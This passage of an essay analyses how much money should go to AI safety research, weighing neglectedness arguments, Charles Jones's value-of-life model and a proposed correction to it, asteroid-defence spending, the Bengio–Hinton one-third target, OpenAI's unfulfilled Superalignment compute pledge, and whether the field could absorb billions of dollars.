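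By the usual test, spending on a public good should rise if the next dollar would bring more than a dollar's worth of benefit to everyone combined. The amount people spend on ice cream doesn't affect whether AI safety passes this test.

The comparison does show that the world could afford to spend more on AI safety. A 1% tax on ice cream would have raised about $600 million in 2018, six times what Toby Ord thought the world spent on reducing existential risk. But the world could also afford to spend more on asteroid surveys, malaria nets and anything else that costs much less than ice cream, so the comparison gives no reason to choose AI safety over them.

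In an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, was unsure whether AI safety deserved priority over preparing for pandemics or preventing nuclear war. But he thought that society was "obviously" spending too little on it. He believed that *The Boss Baby*, a 2017 animated film, had cost more to make and market than anyone had ever spent on long-term AI safety and governance research. He thought this research should get at least "five Boss Babies worth of funding and effort".

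The film reportedly cost about $125 million to make, so five of them would cost $625 million before marketing. Donors expect to give about three times that amount in 2026. That exceeds the minimum that Garfinkel thought nobody could reasonably dispute, but it doesn't show that he would now be satisfied.

### Is the field small for a good reason?

A small budget may reflect an informed judgment that the work isn't worth funding. If all donors had the same values and information, they would move their money around until the next dollar did equal good in every field they funded. A new donor then couldn't use budget size to choose among the funded fields, and the fields with no money would be the worst choices.

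80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health. Few institutes work on preventing it, partly because many scientists think the problem is extremely hard. A donor who saw only the tiny budget would miss that reason.

Critics of AI safety have made related arguments about the danger itself. In *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, Magnus Vinding disputes a scenario in which one AI system takes over the world and pursues a fixed goal. Vinding treats the case for it as eight steps, all of which must hold. If each step has a 75% chance of being right given the earlier ones, the chance that all eight are right is 10%. At 50% per step, it is 0.4%. Vinding still thinks the scenario deserves some priority, but not priority over everything else.

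These percentages are illustrative, but they show how much the third premise matters. Vinding suggests that a supporter might give the whole chain a 77% chance. Someone who gives it 0.4% would value work on that scenario almost 200 times less, which is close to the reduction that the logarithmic model predicts from ten years of funding growth. Donors who agree on every budget figure could therefore still disagree about where the next dollar should go.

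However, multiplying the steps can make the danger look too small, because AI might cause a catastrophe in some other way. Garfinkel rejected parts of the classic argument and cut his estimate of the chance of an existential accident roughly tenfold. He still supported expanding the field, and he noted that some researchers expected serious danger even if AI improved gradually and no single system leapt ahead.

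There was also little sign in 2020 that AI safety's budget was small because experts had examined the field and rejected it. Garfinkel found that very few sceptics had answered the main arguments in detail. He also complained that supporters' newer arguments often existed only in short blog posts, and he was uncomfortable with sending millions of dollars to the field on that basis.

A donor can look for a specific reason why others would undervalue the work. 80,000 Hours suggests that if you care about something ten times as much as the average person, you should expect to do about ten times as much good, by your own standards, by working on it. For AI safety, the obvious candidate is that most people give less weight to future generations, who can't vote or donate. Such a reason is better evidence of an opportunity than a low budget is, but this one means little to a donor who cares mainly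 about people alive today.

### Does safety money also pay for capabilities?

If safety and capabilities research overlap, capabilities researchers do some safety work that nobody counts. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* argues for this reason that AI safety is less neglected than people often say. A commenter agreed that there was some overlap but doubted that most of the related academic subjects would matter much for very advanced AI. They disagree about which research will turn out to be useful, so counting more papers or salaries wouldn't settle the question.

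Overlap also means that safety money can speed up capabilities. Research on how AI models work internally, for example, can help with both. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) models a fund whose safety grants partly leak into capabilities, and proposes that it pay only for projects whose measured link with general capabilities is below a set limit. The fund can tolerate more leakage if its grants produce a lot of safety per unit leaked.

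A spending ratio can understate the harm from leakage, where safety research also advances capabilities, because an idea's effects can be far out of proportion to its cost. At 400 to one, a dollar that counted in full on both sides would raise safety spending by 400 times the percentage by which it raised capabilities spending. But training on human ratings, for example, helped make chatbots commercially successful, and customers' payments now help fund much more powerful models. Leakage is therefore a good reason to be selective about safety projects, but not a reason to reject those that leak very little.

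### Will other people pay later?

A donor in 2016 could have predicted that companies and governments would pay for safety once AI became powerful. To some extent they have, and other donors have paid far more. Later funding reduces the value of early donations, because research that nobody funds today may happen anyway. As Cotton-Barratt explains, the value of a donation is the extra progress it causes at each later date, which is usually much less than the full value of the discovery.

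Even with logarithmic returns, giving early may have no advantage. Suppose all that matters is how much people know about AI safety in 2030, and the field will have spent $10 billion in total by then. A dollar given in 2016 and a dollar given in 2029 each add one dollar to that total, so they do equal good, even though the field was hundreds of times smaller in 2016.

In practice, money spent early can achieve things that later money can't. It can train researchers who go on to teach others, and pay for experiments that must finish before others can start. The danger may also arrive gradually. In the model used by *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), safety knowledge reduces the danger at every later level of capability, so knowledge gained early protects for longer.

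Spending more on safety later may also not make up for lost time. In Gan's model, a company that gives 5% of its computing to safety research needs about eight months to halve the danger from a given AI system. If it gives all of its computing to safety, 20 times as much, it still needs almost three months. A company that waited until the danger was obvious might not have that long.

The companies with the most money may not spend it on safety. *Against racing to AGI* argues that fierce competition gives developers a reason to put most of their human and AI labour into capabilities. Tegmark saw the same problem in climate change and overfishing, where people following their own incentives leave everyone worse off.

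Companies will probably pay for safety work that also improves their products, such as training a model to follow instructions reliably. They have less reason to pay for research that mainly benefits the public, or that might show a profitable model is too dangerous to release. A donor's next dollar is likely to achieve more if it funds this second kind of research, even if the total safety budget is already large.

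## How much spending would be enough?

There is no widely accepted target for AI safety spending, but the two best-known proposals far exceed what the world spends now. The economist Charles Jones argues that the United States could justify spending at least 1% of its GDP, or about $310 billion a year. That figure is justified only if the risk is larger than the 1% he assumes, or if safety spending works better than he assumes. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues want a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethics.

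### The price of a 1% risk

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value of a statistical life, which American agencies use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. They generally put it at about $10 million, based on what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death, together they pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

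At that price, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger comes sometime in the next two decades, the country could spread the cost over 20 years and pay roughly 5% of GDP a year. The calculation puts no value on future generations, but it assumes the money would remove the whole risk.

Jones also points to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit it, mostly through reduced economic activity. Jones admits there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

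### Finding the best share

To allow for spending that only partly works, Jones models a person who divides income between consumption and reducing a single risk of extinction, which arrives at the end of a period of about ten years. The person should keep spending on safety until the last dollar does as much good by improving the odds of survival as it would through consumption. Rearranged, that condition is:

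safety spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%. The value of a life is entered as 180, because $10 million is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. With an effectiveness of 0.01, which Jones considers a cautious guess, and a risk of 1%, the result is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

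The full model replaces the guess about effectiveness with a curve. In the main case the risk is 1%, and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, cutting the risk from 1% to 0.75%. A second year's GDP would remove half of what was left. Jones lowers the value of life from 180 to about 122, because people will be ten years older when the danger arrives and because they discount the future slightly. The best share of income, s, then solves this equation:

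e^(6.93s) = 4.23 × (1 − s)²

The left side rises with s because people use up the most effective spending first, and the right side falls because each further cut in consumption hurts them more. When s is zero, the left side is 1 and the right side is 4.23, so some spending is worthwhile. The two sides are equal, at about 3.0, when s is 15.8%. Spending that share of GDP every year for ten years cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

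The answer changes a lot with the assumed effectiveness, and not always in the same direction.

| Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove | Best yearly spending in Jones's results | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.2% of GDP | 0.93% |
| 50% | 15.8% of GDP | 0.67% |
| 80% | 12.5% of GDP | 0.57% |

The best budget is smaller if spending a year's GDP would remove 80% of the removable risk than if it would remove 50%, because very effective spending achieves most of its risk reduction with the first part of the money. If a year's GDP would remove less than about 15%, the best budget is zero.

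Nobody knows the true values of the model's inputs, so Jones ran the model ten million times with different ones. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, where the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. In his January 2025 draft, Jones called it "optimal" to invest at least 1% of GDP in most scenarios, but in the March version he concluded, slightly more cautiously, that such spending "can be justified".

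### Ten years of spending at the price of one

The main result conflicts with another number in the same paper. Jones estimates that removing all of the removable risk would be worth 60% of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost 158% of one year's GDP, which is more than the full benefit is worth, and would remove only two thirds of that risk.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model measures the value of life in years of consumption. It counts ten years of safety spending but only one year of lost consumption. The mismatch also shows up in dollars, since spending a year's GDP would cost each American $85,000, while cutting the risk from 1% to 0.75% is worth only $25,000 at $10 million per life.

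Charging for all ten years affects the equation in the same way as dividing the risk by ten. The 15.8% is therefore the best share for a 10% risk, and the 8.3% of GDP that Jones gives for a 0.5% risk is the best share for a 5% risk. If the other assumptions stay the same, the best budget for a 1% risk is zero, and no spending is justified until the risk passes about 2.4%. A rough recalculation over Jones's ranges suggests that fewer than one run in five would justify any spending, compared with two in three in the published results. Jones's August 2025 slides repeat the original results.

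The correction doesn't show that current spending is high enough. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Even after the correction, those risks would justify spending about 8% or 16% of GDP a year, although the researchers weren't estimating the risk for the next ten years alone.

The curve is also a weak guide to small budgets, because Jones sets it by guessing what a whole year's GDP, about $31 trillion, would achieve. In the main case, the first $10 billion lowers the chance of extinction by about one in a million. At $10 million per life, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the chance by three in a million. Even with a risk of 1%, someone should support spending the first $10 billion on safety work if they think it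 would lower the chance by at least three times as much as Jones's curve implies. By the same test, spending $310 billion in one year would have to lower the chance by about one in 11,000.

This test applies to a government spending money on its own citizens. For a donor who could instead save lives at about $5,000 each, the bar is about 2,000 times higher.

### Which figure for current spending?

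Jones gives no figure for what the world spends on AI safety now. In an interview for Stanford's business school, he said only that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now" (Gilson, 2026).

Readers are most likely to have seen Jones's figure compared with one from a New York Times column, which DT Next reprinted as *Future-proofing*. Using Stephen McAleese's count of grants, the column put global spending in 2024 at a little over $100 million, or 0.03% of what Jones said could be justified. That total is worldwide, but the target of about $300 billion is 1% of American GDP alone, so the comparison understates the gap between current spending and 1% of world GDP. The $1.85 billion expected for 2026 would raise the share to about 0.6% of Jones's $310 billion.

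Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, used an even older figure, $50 million for 2020, from 80,000 Hours, and called the underinvestment "colossal". In their model, society would give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance 50 years later. It would give up 87.5% every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction.

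These percentages are the most society would pay for complete safety. Growiec and Prettner don't model how much a given sum would reduce the risk, so their results are upper limits on a sensible budget. A government could spend 10% of consumption on research that failed and still face the same risk.

### What governments pay to stop asteroids

In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones's paper, Chevalier (2025) tests whether governments act as if they value a life at anything like $10 million when the danger is extinction. Asteroid defence is a useful comparison because, like AI safety, it is a public good.

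The United States spent less than $2 billion on asteroid defence from 2015 to 2024, and about $300 million in 2025. In 2022 its DART mission changed the path of a harmless asteroid. Chevalier guesses that this work halved the risk, previously about 2.4 in a million per year, of an asteroid strike fatal to all or a large part of the United States. Over ten years, that lowers the risk by 12 in a million and prevents about 4,000 expected American deaths. At a generous cost estimate of $3 billion, the country paid about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for people who will be ten years older.

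If we put $0.75 million into Jones's main case, the best budget is zero even without correcting the units. But a low cost per life doesn't prove that the government values lives so little. Someone who buys a good smoke alarm for $20 may value their life at millions of dollars and have no reason to buy ten more. Chevalier's inference openly assumes that further spending on asteroids would have worked about as well as the first $3 billion.

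The comment is more convincing as a warning about politics. In a 2023 survey, only 9% of American adults thought NASA should stay out of asteroid defence, yet the budget remained small. Chevalier suggests that voters find it hard to judge very small probabilities and countries leave the expense to others. Both problems could be worse for AI, because experts disagree about the size of the risk and a country that holds back gives up immediate profits. When Chevalier wrote in September 2025, Congress and the president had kept asteroid spending in the 2026 budget while cutting spending on AI risk.

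### A third of research budgets

A spending target tied to the AI industry's own budgets doesn't require an estimate of the risk. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use (*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, 2023). Reuters reported the call on 24 October 2023, a week before Britain's international AI safety summit (*Governments, firms should spend more on AI safety, top researchers say*). According to The Logic, Bengio and Hinton had earlier argued for a ratio as high as one to one.

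The money would pay for much more than work on preventing extinction. Bengio and colleagues include research on making AI systems honest, understanding how they work and testing them for dangerous abilities, but also on reducing bias and defending against AI-assisted cyberattacks. They give no calculation to support a third rather than a quarter or a half.

| Target | Yearly amount | Compared with the $1.85 billion expected for 2026 |
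|---|---|---|
| 1% of American GDP (Jones) | $310 billion | 168 times |
| A third of 1% of American GDP, from Jones's slides | $100 billion | 54 times |
| A third of the research budgets of OpenAI and Anthropic (Bengio and colleagues) | $15–23 billion | 8 to 12 times |

The last row is a rough figure for only two companies. It overstates the extra money they would have to spend, because their existing safety teams would count towards the third, and the training that makes chatbots polite and useful might too.

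No major AI company or government appears to have adopted the one-third target. The closest thing to it was an earlier promise from OpenAI, which in July 2023 set up a Superalignment team to work on controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never received anything close to that amount. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said managers repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, when about 25 people were left, and did not respond to Kahn's questions.

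One of these people said that OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. The promise was also based on the computing that OpenAI had in July 2023. If the company's computing tripled every year, as its spending on computing has, 20% of the 2023 amount would be about 2% of the 2025 amount. Such a promise would be useful only if the company named a share of its current computing, defined safety work and let an outsider check the records.

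The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed in 2026 that companies set aside minimum shares of their computing for customers and for safety research that outsiders can inspect. Gan asks whether customers or capabilities research should give up computing if safety research gets more. Taking it from customers reduces the services they get now, while taking it from capabilities research makes them wait longer for better models. In the main version of Gan's model, taking it from capabilities research harms customers less once that research uses more than about 64% of a company's computing. In one leading company's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of computing costs went to uses other than serving paying customers, so on those figures the computing should come from capabilities research.

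Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a Future of Life Institute report that found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier voluntary commitments to pause. Those commitments weren't about budgets, but the companies' retreat from them suggests that a spending promise would need a law or a contract behind it.

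### Could the field use billions of dollars?

A spending target in the billions is of little use if the money can't be spent well. According to a 2026 proposal on the blog The Counterfactual, AI safety research can't absorb billions of dollars because only a few thousand people work on AI risk and only about 30 to 60 choose which projects to fund. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team gave out $140 million in a year with three grant investigators.

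That shortage may be temporary. The proposal quotes Julian Hazell, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, who said his team had roughly tripled both its staff and its grants in a year while the good done per dollar stayed about the same. If returns were logarithmic, tripling the whole field's spending would cut the value of the next dollar by two thirds. Hazell was judging his own team's grants, and one team isn't the whole field, but his experience is some reason to think more grantmakers could find more good projects.

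The Counterfactual proposes spending the first billions outside research, on films, advertising, political campaigns and lobbying. People in these industries already know how to use large budgets. The AI industry spent $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm spent $310,000. The Counterfactual argues that companies can ignore even excellent safety research unless a law makes them use it.

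The proposal's own example shows the risk of this plan. The documentary *The AI Doc* had an Oscar-winning director and rave reviews, but it sold only about 64,000 tickets in American cinemas. The proposal attributes the low sales to distribution, noting that *The Social Dilemma*, a film about social media, reached 100 million households through Netflix. That may be right, but a large audience doesn't guarantee a good law. This spending also wouldn't count as AI safety research, so a government could meet a research target without any of it.

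For research, the proposal suggests hiring senior scientists away from capabilities work at $500,000 to $1 million a year each. Hiring a thousand would cost up to $1 billion a year and would more than double the roughly 600 technical researchers McAleese counted in 2025. But if safety groups mostly bid for the same few people, the money would raise salaries without adding much research.

Safety research could spend money faster on computing than on hiring. The Superalignment team had researchers and ideas but too few chips, and one person familiar with its work told Kahn that the shortage had held back its more ambitious plans. Giving safety researchers 5% of the computing that OpenAI expected to buy in 2026 would cost $2.5 billion. AI agents could use much of that computing if people could check their work fast enough.

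Jones's idea of spending includes more than research budgets. In his slides, he asks whether to slow AI development, concentrate on narrow uses such as medicine, or tax AI chips to pay for safety research. In the Covid comparison, most of the 4% of GDP was lost economic activity. A delay in AI that cost the economy $310 billion would count in the same way, and it wouldn't require more grantmakers. But it would need international agreement, since other countries could otherwise continue.

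The Counterfactual would put any remaining money into billion-dollar prizes for solving important technical problems and into an endowment for later years. A prize costs little if nobody wins it, but judging the entries requires a clear definition of a solution, which is hard to write when researchers disagree about what would make an AI system safe. A reader of the proposal suggested starting with $1 million for six months of trials and focus groups, followed by a plan for spending $100 million.
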